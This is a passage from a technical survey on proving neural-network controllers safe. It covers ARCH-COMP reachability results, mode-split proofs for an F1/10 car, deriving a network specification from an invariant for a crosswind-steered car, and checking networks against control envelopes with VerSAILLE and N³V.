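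Current tools use set representations that preserve such dependencies. JuliaReach, for example, describes the plant's states with Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. But the plant and the network are usually nonlinear, so each step adds new error, and a computed set with many dimensions often fails to shrink back inside an earlier one. Daggitt and colleagues observe that whole-loop guarantees usually cover a bounded time and that performance degrades rapidly as the system or the horizon grows.

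A higher control frequency usually improves a robot's behaviour but shrinks the region that tools can prove safe, because the same period contains more steps and each one adds error (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024). Their paper, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, analyses a network that acts continuously. The method divides the state space into cells, approximates the network in each cell by a linear function plus an error bound, and computes which cells the system can enter next. This produces a finite graph, and searching it until no new cells appear gives a guarantee for unbounded time. Their example, a taxiing aircraft, has only two state variables, distance from the centre line and heading error. Each added variable multiplies the number of cells, so the method suits small systems.

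### What current tools achieve

The best evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition with a category for plants controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table gives the times of three of the tools on some of the benchmarks. A listed time means that the tool proved the requirement.

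| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s (30) | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s (50) | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s (20) | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
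| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | smaller initial set only | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | unknown | no result | unknown |

No tool proved a benchmark of more than 50 control steps from its full set of starting states. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so its benchmark has 500 steps. CORA verified this benchmark in 227 seconds after reducing each range of starting values to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume of starting states. The networks are also small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons.

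Difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, whereas CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after each starting range was cut to a hundredth of its width. Docking has four variables and linear dynamics, yet nobody has solved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear requirement, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the other spacecraft. That is probably only part of the explanation, because CORA's computed set "explodes over time" even though the simulated runs look stable.

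The two navigation networks have the same architecture and task, but the developers trained one on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that network about 180 times faster than the other. When a whole-loop analysis fails, retraining the network may therefore help more than changing the tool.

Some verdicts depend on how the benchmark models the loop. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously. It found a violation on a single pendulum, while the other three tools proved that the same network meets the requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds. In a vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after most advisories, but the tools examined only fixed strategies. At one initial climb rate, the aircraft is safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration but unsafe if the pilot always picks the worst.

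Finding violations takes much less computing time than proving safety. Three tools showed in under seven seconds that the controller of a 12-variable aeroplane model breaks its requirement. JuliaReach started from the highest value in every range and reached a violation within seven control periods.

Progress on these benchmarks has nearly stopped. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks and found that the returning tools had verified only one more instance than in 2024. Outcomes in 2026 were essentially the same, although JuliaReach became faster, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. NNV, a Vanderbilt University tool that took part in 2025 but not in 2026, gave definite answers on six of the 12 benchmarks and returned "unknown" on the rest because its enclosures were too conservative. POLAR, another well-known tool,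 took part in neither round.

### Splitting the task by operating mode

When a task consists of short manoeuvres that recur in any order, an engineer can analyse the whole loop for each manoeuvre and connect the results by induction. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* for a simulated F1/10 car, a small autonomous racer. The track may be any sequence of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. The car must never touch a wall.

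Each kind of segment is a mode, with a pre-region of states in which the car may enter and a post-region in which it must leave. The proof has two parts:

- From every state in a mode's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region in finite time without touching a wall.
- Every state in a post-region lies in the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

If the car starts in a pre-region, it completes the first segment safely, enters the next pre-region, and so on for a track of any length. The pre-regions serve as an inductive invariant, but the car has to return to one only once per segment. Tool error accumulates within each segment but does not carry over to the next.

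The car senses its surroundings with a laser scanner, which the researchers reduced from 1,081 rays to 21 because the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of rays. One network predicts the current mode, and a steering network for that mode sets the angle of the front wheels ten times a second. The mode predictor can be wrong, for example when a corner is beyond the scanner's 5 m range. The proof therefore covers the complete controller, including what happens when it uses the wrong steering network.

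Ivanov and colleagues generated the regions with an algorithm that simulated the car, recorded which states led to crashes and which led to other states, and fitted the smallest boxes consistent with those records. The resulting pre-region was 8 cm wide and 24 cm long, with the heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead and the speed fixed at 2.4 m/s. The proof then used slightly larger boxes to allow for the tool's over-approximation. The researchers needed three or four attempts with different training rewards to get a controller that passed.

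For each turn, the researchers divided the pre-region into 1,000 pieces. The average time per piece ranged from 5.8 hours for the 90-degree right turn to 12.2 hours for the 120-degree right turn. The four turns took about 36,500 hours in total, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if each piece occupied one core. Only about 5% of this time went into bounding the networks' outputs. Much of the rest went into analysing the scanner, because a ray that might hit either of two walls creates two cases to follow.

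The controller's sampling delay also greatly increased the computing time. The controller can change mode only when it next samples the scanner, and by then the car may have moved up to about 25 cm into the new segment. When the researchers ignored this delay, 20 pieces per turn were enough and each took two to three hours, so the total computing time was about 175 times smaller.

Straights needed a separate argument because they can be any length above a minimum. The obvious invariant, that the car always stays in the permitted region, fails because a car near the edge and pointing slightly outwards leaves before the network steers it back. The researchers instead proved that the car keeps returning to a smaller set and stays within safe limits in between. The proof had 20 pieces, which took just under an hour each, and one inductive step, which took a few minutes.

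The result is an unbounded-time guarantee for a learned controller that steers from laser data, which is more than any ARCH-COMP entry provides. It holds for a simulated car at constant throttle on an empty track made of known segments. The networks are also harder to replace than the method's structure suggests. The mode predictor may select the wrong steering network, so changing one network can affect the proof of several modes.

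### Choosing an approach

The duration of the requirement is usually the first thing to consider. The warehouse robot's emergency stop lasts 1.1 seconds from the braking decision to standstill, which is easily short enough for a whole-loop tool to analyse. For a requirement with no time limit, such as "the car never leaves the road", a split proof is the usual choice. Splitting by mode is an alternative if the robot repeats a few short manoeuvres, and a cell graph may be enough if the robot has only two or three state variables.

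Whole-loop analysis suits a manoeuvre with a tightly controlled start, such as a robot leaving a charging dock. In the unicycle benchmark, each position coordinate is initially known to within 0.05, and the proof covers only runs that begin in that region. If the robot can start almost anywhere in its operating range, the analysis must divide that range into an unmanageable number of pieces, whereas a symbolic system proof can cover it all at once.

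A split proof requires ψ, and Ivanov and colleagues argue that finding ψ is essentially the same problem as finding an invariant for the loop. Finding ψ is realistic when the network has a few physical inputs and engineers already understand the control problem, perhaps because the network replaces a conventional controller whose proof is known. It is much harder when the network was trained from scratch and nobody can say why it works. Whole-loop analysis has an advantage in that case because it examines the actual network rather than every function that satisfies ψ.

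The choice also depends on what changes the team expects. Whole-loop analysis must be rerun after any change to the network, the plant model or the control period, which matters little if a run takes 33 seconds but a lot if it takes 19 days. With a split proof, retraining means redoing only the network proof, and a change to the plant means redoing only the system proof, as long as the same ψ is still sufficient. A team that retrains every week, or sells one robot with several networks, will probably save more time than it spends finding ψ.

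Even a team that plans a split proof should try a whole-loop tool first. Within seconds, the tool may find a run that violates the system requirement. In that case, no ψ that the network satisfies can be sufficient to prove the requirement for that model of the robot, and the team can fix the controller before starting the system proof.

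## Deriving a controller network's specification from an invariant

If a quick search finds no violation, the team can start on the system proof, which requires a ψ. For a controller network, an engineer can often derive ψ by trying to prove that some set of states is an inductive invariant. At some point the proof requires a fact about the network's output, and that fact becomes the specification. The crosswind car example is small enough to work through by hand.

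### The crosswind car

In 1990, Boyer, Green and Moore verified a conventional program that keeps a vehicle on course in a changing crosswind. In *Vehicle* (2022), Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network and made the sensor imperfect. Their car drives along a straight road 6 m wide, and only its sideways motion matters. The state consists of the car's position p (in metres from the centre line), its sideways velocity v, the wind speed w and the latest sensor reading. The car is on the road if |p| ≤ 3.

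Time advances in steps, taken here as one second each. Four things happen in each step, and primes mark the new values:

1. The wind speed shifts by some δ between −1 and 1, so w′ = w + δ.
2. The car moves to p′ = p + v + w′.
3. The sensor measures the new position with an error e₀ of at most 0.25 m, giving the reading x₀ = p′ + e₀.
4. The network receives x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and its output c changes the velocity to v′ = v + c.

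All state variables start at zero. Only changes in wind speed are bounded, so the wind speed and the car's velocity can both become arbitrarily large. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road.

### From the road's edge to a bound on the network

The network runs after the car has moved, so its output cannot affect p′. It first affects the position one step later, which is

p″ = p′ + v′ + w′ + δ′ = p′ + (v + w′) + c + δ′,

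where δ′ is the next wind shift. The network receives neither v nor w, so a condition on its inputs and output cannot mention them. But v + w′ is just the distance that the car moved in the last step, p′ − p. Substituting this gives

p″ = c + 2p′ − p + δ′.

The network does not receive the true positions either, only readings of them. Writing e₁ for the error in the previous reading, p′ = x₀ − e₀ and p = x₁ − e₁, so

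p″ = (c + 2x₀ − x₁) − 2e₀ + e₁ + δ′.

The bracket now contains only the network's inputs and output. It is a prediction of the car's next position. The part 2x₀ − x₁ assumes that the car repeats its last movement, and c is the correction. Outside the bracket, the sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 m and the wind at most 1 m. With 3 m between the centre line and the edge, this leaves 1.25 m for the bracket. While the car is on the road its readings lie within 3.25 m of the centre, so the specification is:

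whenever |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, |c + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

The constants match those in the 2022 paper. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same short title, also uses them, as do Daggitt and colleagues in their 2026 proofs. A car exactly 3 m from the centre still counts as on the road, so "at most 1.25" would also have been enough.

The ideal output is c = x₁ − 2x₀, which makes the bracket zero and keeps the car within 1.75 m of the centre. The output of a network that satisfies ψ may differ from this ideal by any amount less than 1.25. The network in the 2022 paper has three layers and over 20,000 nodes, a size that Daggitt and colleagues call "complete overkill" for this problem.

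### The invariant

The algebra covers one use of the network and assumes that both readings are in range. A proof for all future time needs a set of states that the car never leaves. The set of all states with |p| < 3 does not work, because a car that is 2.9 m from the centre and moving outwards at 5 m/s with no wind is still on the road but will be off it a second later, whatever the network does.

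The missing condition comes from the equation for the next position, p + v + w + δ. For the car to stay within 3 m under every permitted wind shift, p + v + w has to stay within 2 m. This gives an invariant with three conditions:

- |p| < 3
- |p + v + w| < 2
- the latest reading is within 0.25 m of p.

The starting state satisfies all three, because every variable is zero. Now suppose that they hold at the start of a step. The new position is p + v + w + δ, which is less than 2 + 1 = 3 m from the centre, so the first condition holds again. The third holds again because of the limit on sensor error. Both readings are therefore within 3.25 m of the centre, and ψ applies. For the second condition,

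p′ + v′ + w′ = c + 2p′ − p = (c + 2x₀ − x₁) − 2e₀ + e₁,

which is less than 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 in size. All three conditions hold at the end of the step, so by induction they hold for ever, and the car never leaves the road. The only fact about the network that the proof uses is ψ.

The invariant does not limit v and w separately, so it allows a wind of 1,000 m/s if the car is steering into it at about the same speed. No bounded set of states can be an invariant for this car, because the wind can go on rising. A tool that stores a box, meaning one interval per variable, would never succeed with these variables. The invariant becomes a box if the engineer instead describes the car by p, p + v + w and the error in the latest reading.

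The 1990 problem has an invariant of the same shape. Because the problem uses whole numbers and a perfect sensor, the invariant can be written as a list of 13 pairs, each giving a position and a value of v + w. Imandra, a company that makes an automated reasoning system, does this in a worked example. The pair (3, −1) represents a car at the edge of the road moving back towards the centre. All 13 pairs satisfy |p| ≤ 3 and |p + v + w| ≤ 2.

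Imandra also proves that if the wind stays constant for at least four steps, the vehicle returns to the centre line and stays there until the wind changes. The network specification ψ does not imply this, because a network that always outputs x₁ − 2x₀ + 1 satisfies ψ but, in still air with a perfect sensor, keeps the vehicle 1 m from the centre line forever. A team that needed the vehicle to return to the centre line would have to derive another specification.

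### Robust but unsafe, and the reverse

The table gives the car's distance from the centre under three controllers, with a perfect sensor and a wind that rises by 1 m/s every second. The first controller always gives the ideal output. The second always outputs 0. The third adds 1 to the ideal output when x₀ is zero or positive and subtracts 1 when x₀ is negative, so its output jumps by 2 at the centre line.

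| Step | Wind (m/s) | Ideal output | Always 0 | Jumps at the centre line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 2 | 2 | 1 m | 3 m | 2 m |
| 3 | 3 | 1 m | 6 m | 2 m |
| 4 | 4 | 1 m | 10 m | 2 m |

Like the cart's network in the first section, the controller that always outputs 0 is perfectly robust but unsafe. The car reaches the edge at step 2 and leaves the road at step 3. Checking ψ would have revealed this without a simulation. After the first step, the readings are x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 0, so c + 2x₀ − x₁ = 2, which exceeds 1.25.

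The jumping controller fails any reasonable robustness test at the centre line, because two nearly identical readings on either side of the line produce outputs that differ by 2. But its output is always within 1 of the ideal, so it satisfies ψ, and the car stays within 2.75 m of the centre under any permitted wind and sensor error. A ReLU network can't jump exactly, but it can make the same change over as narrow a range of readings as its weights allow.

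Training for robustness could even make the network proof impossible, because it reduces how much the output changes for each metre of change in the readings. At x₀ = 3.25 and x₁ = −3.25, ψ requires an output below −8.5, and with both signs reversed it requires one above 8.5. Between these points each reading changes by 6.5 m and the output must change by more than 17. A network whose output never changes by more than 2.6 per metre therefore cannot satisfy ψ.

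### How other components change the specification

The constants in ψ depend on the road, the wind and the sensor. For a road of half-width H, wind shifts of at most W per step and sensor errors of at most E, the same proof gives

whenever |x₀| ≤ H + E and |x₁| ≤ H + E, |c + 2x₀ − x₁| < H − W − 3E.

| Change | Readings to cover | Bound on the network |
|---|---|---|
| None (H = 3, W = 1, E = 0.25) | ±3.25 | 1.25 |
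| Sensor error up to 0.3 | ±3.3 | 1.1 |
| Sensor error up to 0.5 | ±3.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensor error up to 0.1 | ±3.1 | 1.7 |
| Wind shifts up to 1.2 | ±3.25 | 1.05 |
| Road 5 m wide | ±2.75 | 0.75 |

Of these, sensor error reduces the network's margin the most. Each extra centimetre of sensor error reduces the margin by three centimetres, because the current reading counts twice and the previous reading once. At a sensor error of two-thirds of a metre, the network has no margin left, and this proof fails even for the ideal output.

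If the manufacturer switches to a cheaper sensor with errors of up to 0.3 m, the old proof is no longer enough, even though the network hasn't changed. The old bound of 1.25 allows a position of up to 1.25 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.15 m, which is 15 cm off the road. The new sensor can also produce readings outside the range the verifier checked. The team has to rerun the network proof with a bound of 1.1, and retrain the network if the proof fails.

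A better sensor requires no new work, because its contract refines the old one. The team can keep the extra accuracy as a margin or use it to relax the network's bound to 1.7.

### The general procedure

The derivation for the car follows a pattern that works for other controllers:

1. Write down how each state variable changes in one step, and put a bound on every disturbance and sensor error.
2. Guess an invariant. Begin with the safe states, and add whatever condition is needed for them to remain safe after one step. Repeat this for each added condition until the network's output appears in the equations.
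3. Substitute the equations into the invariant's conditions on the next state.
4. Rearrange these conditions to isolate the network's output and inputs, replacing any variable that the network does not receive.
5. Bound the remaining terms. The result is the condition Q on the network's output, and P is the set of inputs that can occur inside the invariant.

The car needed only one addition in step 2, because the condition |p + v + w| < 2, applied to the next state, already involves the network's output. A robot generally needs more additions if its command affects its position through several intermediate variables, such as motor torque, then acceleration, then velocity.

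P should come from the invariant, not from the ranges that occurred in training. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses an invariant to determine the states in which a network must act safely. It takes the condition on the network's outputs from a control envelope, a method the next section covers.

Step 4 is easy for the car because every equation is linear. If a steering command acts through a trigonometric function, or multiplies another variable, the resulting specification is usually nonlinear, and most verifiers accept only linear ones. Daggitt and colleagues left the ARCH-COMP benchmarks out of their 2026 study for this reason. An engineer can replace the nonlinear condition with a stricter linear one, but this leaves the network a smaller margin. Induction still works for nonlinear plants, as the same study shows with a drug-dosing controller.

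### When the step fails

A failed proof attempt often produces a state inside the candidate invariant whose next state lies outside it. The repair depends on why this happens.

If the robot cannot reach that state, the candidate invariant is too large, and the engineer adds a condition to exclude the state. For example, |p + v + w| < 2 excludes the car that is 2.9 m out and moving at 5 m/s. If thousands of simulated runs from the starting states never come near the problem state, it is probably unreachable, but only the repaired proof can confirm this.

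If the state is reachable, the specification may be too loose. With a bound of 1.5 on the car's network, p + v + w could reach almost 2.25 m, and the next gust could carry the car to 3.25 m. The engineer then tightens ψ and checks whether the trained network still satisfies it.

If the trained network itself gives the output that takes the robot out of the set, tightening ψ will not help. The network needs retraining or the set needs changing. If no output would keep the robot inside, the problem is in the set, the hardware or the requirement. For a faulty controller in the 1990 problem, Imandra automatically found three successive wind shifts of +1 that take the vehicle off course.

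Shrinking the candidate doesn't always help, because the robot then has less room to stay inside it. The car cannot stay within 1.5 m of the centre even with the ideal output, because wind and sensor error together can move it 1.75 m.

### Checking a candidate automatically

Once somebody has proposed an invariant, a computer can do much of the remaining work. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automate the proof that a given candidate is never left in one step. They write this condition as

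(Inv and Network and Environment) implies Inv′,

where Inv is the candidate, Network relates the network's inputs to its outputs, Environment describes the plant's response, and Inv′ is the candidate applied to the next state. General-purpose logic solvers struggle with the network part, and network verifiers struggle with the environment part. Zhou and Tripakis therefore introduce an intermediate condition, the bridge, and prove two smaller statements:

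1. (Inv and Network) implies Bridge
2. (Bridge and Environment) implies Inv′

The bridge does the job of ψ, but the algorithm builds it from the trained network instead of deriving it from the physics.

A bridge that mentions only the network's outputs may be too weak. Zhou and Tripakis give the example of a counter that should run through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. The network outputs −1 to add one and 1 to reset. A bridge on the outputs alone can require only that each is −1 or 1, which allows the network to output −1 at 3 and take the counter to 4. The bridge must therefore specify which output goes with which input. The car's specification also relates output to input, by bounding c + 2x₀ − x₁. Because the ideal output ranges from −9.75 to 9.75, a bound on c alone would guarantee almost nothing about safety.

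The algorithm starts with the whole candidate as one region. A bounding tool, AutoLIRPA, computes limits on the network's outputs over the region, and the logic solver Z3 then checks the plant's response:

- If every possible next state is inside the candidate, the region passes.
- If every possible next state is outside, the candidate is not an invariant and the algorithm stops.
- Otherwise, the algorithm halves the region along every dimension and checks each piece.

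Splitting the inputs this way would take some effort for the car's specification. Over a square of readings h metres wide, the ideal output varies by 1.5h either side of its middle value, and so does 2x₀ − x₁. A tool that bounds the two separately gets ±3h for their sum, which is actually zero. Repeated halving brings this below 1.25 only once each range of readings is cut into 16, which makes 256 squares. Marabou can check the specification without this splitting because it accepts conditions that mix inputs and outputs, which is why Daggitt and colleagues chose it.

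Zhou and Tripakis tested their method on an object moving through a two-dimensional maze, using two-layer networks with 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer. In half the tests, the object's response to each command varied unpredictably between 50% and 100% of its nominal size. Z3 took 40 to 52 seconds to check the whole condition for the smallest networks and exceeded the one-hour limit for every network with more than 56 neurons per layer. The split method finished all 18 tests in under six seconds each, proving 17 candidate invariants and refuting one. The object may still stay within the safe region in the refuted case, because the states that escape the candidate may be unreachable.

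These running times are encouraging, but the maze has only two state variables. With twelve, each split would produce 4,096 pieces instead of four. The algorithm may also keep splitting forever. Because the bridge describes one network, a team has to compute a new one after retraining the network, whereas the car's ψ stays the same. Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate invariant themselves and leave generating it automatically to future work.

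### Finding a candidate automatically

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, search for an invariant when the controller is already fixed, for instance because a vendor has submitted it to a regulator. Network verifiers work best with boxes, but the invariant of a nonlinear system is rarely a box. They therefore train a second, invertible network to transform the state variables so that a chosen box becomes an invariant in the new variables. They then use αβ-CROWN to try to prove that, in these variables, a system that starts in the box is still in it after one step. If the proof succeeds, transforming the box back gives an invariant in the original variables. Describing the crosswind car by p, p + v + w and the sensor error is a simple, manual change of variables with the same aim.

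The method found an invariant for all 45 systems tested, while the baseline found none. That comparison is weak evidence, because Song and colleagues adapted the baseline from a method that adjusts the controller during the search, which their problem does not allow. A safety proof also requires the invariant to exclude every unsafe state and contain the robot's starting states. Even then, the proof covers only one complete closed loop. A neural network defines the invariant's boundary, so an engineer would find it hard to derive a readable ψ from it.

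Another approach trains a network to serve as the proof certificate. For example, a barrier certificate is a function of the state whose value separates the states the robot can reach from the unsafe ones. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a scheme in which a learner fits the certificate to sampled states and a solver checks it against the full model. When the check fails, the solver's counterexample guides the next round of learning. Daggitt and colleagues object that such certificates are opaque and themselves unverified. A successful solver check verifies the certificate but does not make it less opaque.

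The invariant of a system with many components can be too complicated to find in one piece. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, attribute much of this complexity to the requirement that the invariant hold under every action of the whole system. They give each component an assume-guarantee contract and search for a local invariant that proves the contract. Together, the local invariants form an invariant of the whole system. In their larger case study, they found an invariant, with some human guidance, for a protocol used at MongoDB to keep copies of a database consistent. This protocol was beyond existing automatic methods.

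Neither of their case studies contains a neural network or a physical plant, and their components interact only through shared actions, with no state variables in common. A robot's sensor, controller and plant all depend on the same changing position, so the method would need adapting. Even so, the car's invariant divides in a similar way. The condition that the latest reading is within 0.25 m of the true position follows from the sensor's contract alone, and only the condition on p + v + w depends on the network.

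## Using an already verified controller as the specification

Finding an invariant is usually the hardest part of a system proof, but for some tasks, such as conventional cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance, control engineers have already published a safety proof that includes one. A team that wants a neural network to do such a task can reuse the proof and show only that the network is an acceptable replacement for the verified controller.

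Two methods take this approach. VerSAILLE requires every command from the network to belong to a set of commands proved safe. The RoboChart method requires every network output to stay within a tolerance of the conventional controller's output for the same input.

### Control envelopes and differential dynamic logic

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) introduced VerSAILLE in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that gives the set of commands proved safe in each state. For a car approaching another car, the envelope might permit any acceleration while the gap is long and only hard braking once it is short. The envelope leaves the choice among permitted commands to the network, which can learn to save energy or keep the passengers comfortable.

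The envelope's proof must be in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In dL, an engineer describes the system as a program built from these parts:

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := * | Set x to any value |
| ?Q | Continue if Q is true; otherwise discard this run |
| x′ = t & Q | Let x change at rate t for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
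| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α* | Run α any number of times |

The formula [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of α. A safety claim about a robot usually has the form

φ → [(ctrl; plant)*] ψ,

where φ describes the starting states, ctrl the controller, plant the physical motion and ψ the safe states. The star allows any number of control cycles, and the motion may stop after any length of time. The formula therefore says that the robot is safe at every future moment, including the moments between control decisions. Engineers can prove such formulas in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL. The proof uses an inductive invariant, as in the previous section, but treats the motion as continuous instead of dividing it into one-second steps.

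### The cruise-control envelope

Teuber and colleagues explain the method with adaptive cruise control. One car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, s the closing speed (positive while the gap shrinks) and b the braking command, where a negative b means acceleration. The gap changes at rate −s and the closing speed at rate −b. The controller chooses a new b between −A and B at least every T seconds. The requirement is that p always stays above zero.

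From a closing speed of s, full braking uses up s²/(2B) of the gap before the cars stop approaching each other. The invariant says that this much room is available:

p > 0 and s² < 2Bp.

The published invariant also allows s² = 2Bp, but a closing car in that state would only just touch the car in front. Under full braking, the quantity 2Bp − s² stays constant, so a car inside the invariant remains inside it. The envelope therefore always permits full braking. It permits any other command b if there will still be room to brake when the next decision is due:

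(s − bT)² < 2B(p − sT + bT²/2).

The left side is the square of the closing speed after T seconds, and the bracketed term on the right is the gap at that time. Some commands make the gap start growing again within the T seconds, so that it is smallest partway through, and a further condition covers these.

The next table applies these conditions at a gap of 5, with the values that Teuber and colleagues use, T = 0.1 and A = B = 100. If the units are metres and seconds, the car would brake at about ten times the acceleration due to gravity, so the example tests the method but does not model a realistic car.

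| Closing speed | Gap that full braking uses up | Commands the envelope permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Any |
| 20 | 2.0 | Any braking, or acceleration of up to 37 |
| 25 | 3.1 | Braking of at least 22 |
| 30 | 4.5 | Braking of at least 81 |
| 31 | 4.8 | Braking of at least 93 |
| 35 | 6.1 | Not applicable: the state is outside the invariant |

Nobody has to extract these conditions by hand. ModelPlex, an existing technique for dL, turns the envelope's program into a formula that relates the state before a control decision to the state after it. If the formula is true of a decision, the envelope could have made that decision. Engineers can use such formulas as runtime monitors, which check each command while the robot operates. VerSAILLE uses the formula before the robot operates, as the network's specification:

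for every state in the invariant, the network's command satisfies the ModelPlex formula.

### Why the guarantee has no time limit

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network meets this specification. The car starts inside the invariant, so the envelope permits the network's first command. The envelope's proof covers every permitted command, so the gap stays positive until the next decision, and the car is still inside the invariant at that point. The same argument applies to every later command.

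In the notation of the first section, this specification is ψ, and the envelope's proof serves as the system proof. A network is not a dL program, so Teuber and colleagues construct a program that behaves exactly like the network. They then prove that if the network meets the specification, the safety formula holds when this program replaces the envelope. Their theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions.

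The guarantee can still be limited to a range of values, because a network is reliable only over the range on which it was trained. VerSAILLE lets engineers restrict the proof to that range by adding a test to the plant that discards any run leaving it. For cruise control, the range is a gap of 0 to 100 and a relative speed of up to 200 in either direction. If the car drops back to a gap of 110, the guarantee no longer applies. When the car catches up, it might re-enter the range at a closing speed of 150, but the invariant requires less than about 141 at a gap of 100. A real system would need a separate rule for this, such as handing control back to the network only when the car is inside the invariant.

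### Splitting a nonlinear query

The cruise-control condition contains the square of the closing speed, the square of the network's output and the product of the two, so most verifiers cannot check it directly. They also expect a simple logical structure, whereas the ModelPlex formula combines several cases with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm called Mosaic, which turns one nonlinear query into many linear ones. Their tool N³V implements it for ReLU networks, using the existing verifier nnenum. It works in four stages:

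1. It encloses each curve between straight-line segments.
2. It cuts the input space into regions, so that within each region the same linear input conditions apply. For each region it gathers all the unsafe outputs into one query.
3. It runs nnenum on each query to find every set of inputs that might violate the specification. Within each set, every ReLU is either always active or always inactive, so the network reduces to a linear formula.
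4. It asks the logic solver Z3 whether any point in each set violates the original nonlinear condition.

The straight lines in the first stage cause false alarms. For closing speeds between 10 and 20, for example, the line 30s − 200 lies above the curve s². At a speed of 15 it gives 250 instead of 225, which overstates the room needed for full braking by 0.125. A network that leaves slightly less room than the line requires may still be safe. Using two segments instead of one would cut the largest error to a quarter of its size, but would create more regions to check.

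The fourth stage removes the remaining false alarms. It is manageable because Z3 only has to handle a linear formula in a few inputs instead of the whole network. With this stage, Mosaic is sound and complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions over bounded ranges. Given enough time, it either proves the specification or finds a real violation.

Gathering the unsafe outputs in the second stage also greatly reduces the number of queries. For one of the aircraft networks described below, the formula's logical structure allowed up to 39 trillion combinations of linear conditions, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries. For the cruise-control formula, it reduced 2,400 combinations to 20 queries.

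Teuber and colleagues tried six general-purpose solvers on the same problem, using two cruise-control networks, and none could solve it. Three exceeded the 12-hour limit, one ran out of memory, and Z3 and its variant Z3++ returned "unknown". N³V solved it in 87 seconds for one network and 124 seconds for the other.

### Three case studies

The larger of the two original cruise-control networks had four layers of 64 ReLUs. N³V found that about 3% of the network's inputs led to unsafe commands. One unsafe region lay around a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, where the table above requires braking of at least 22. In simulation, a wrong decision there led to a crash.

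Because N³V lists every unsafe region, the researchers could target those regions when retraining the network. They started about 13% of the new training runs inside them and repeated the process once. The retrained network was safe except when the cars were almost touching, at gaps below 0.08 and closing speeds of up to 2. A simple emergency brake could handle those states. Each analysis took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation.

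The second study concerned vertical collision avoidance. Its networks are related to the ACAS Xu networks in the first section, but they tell the pilot to climb or descend rather than to turn. Each has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which network runs. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope for this task safe in dL. Teuber and colleagues checked the networks against that envelope for intruders in level flight, with height differences of up to 8,000 ft and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet.

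| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Four advisories to strengthen a climb or descent | unsafe | 3.66 to 4.89 each | 5,259 to 11,323 each |

In one encounter, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more when the network reverses the advisory to a descent at the same rate. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later, although a different advisory would have avoided it.

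The "safe" results for two of the eight networks do not show that the whole system is safe, because the advisory from one network decides which network runs next. Like the earlier proof, the analysis also ignores "clear of conflict" advisories, so it would not catch a network that fails to warn the pilot when it should. When the researchers partially searched encounters in which the intruder climbs or descends, they found violations for these two networks too.

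The third study shows that tests can miss unsafe behavior. The researchers adapted an existing safety proof for a Zeppelin that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind, then trained a network to steer it. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V then took 4.1 hours to check the network against the specification derived from the proof. It found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space, including 72 regions with confirmed violations. Training and testing had both used random wind, which almost never produces the sequences of gusts that cause trouble.

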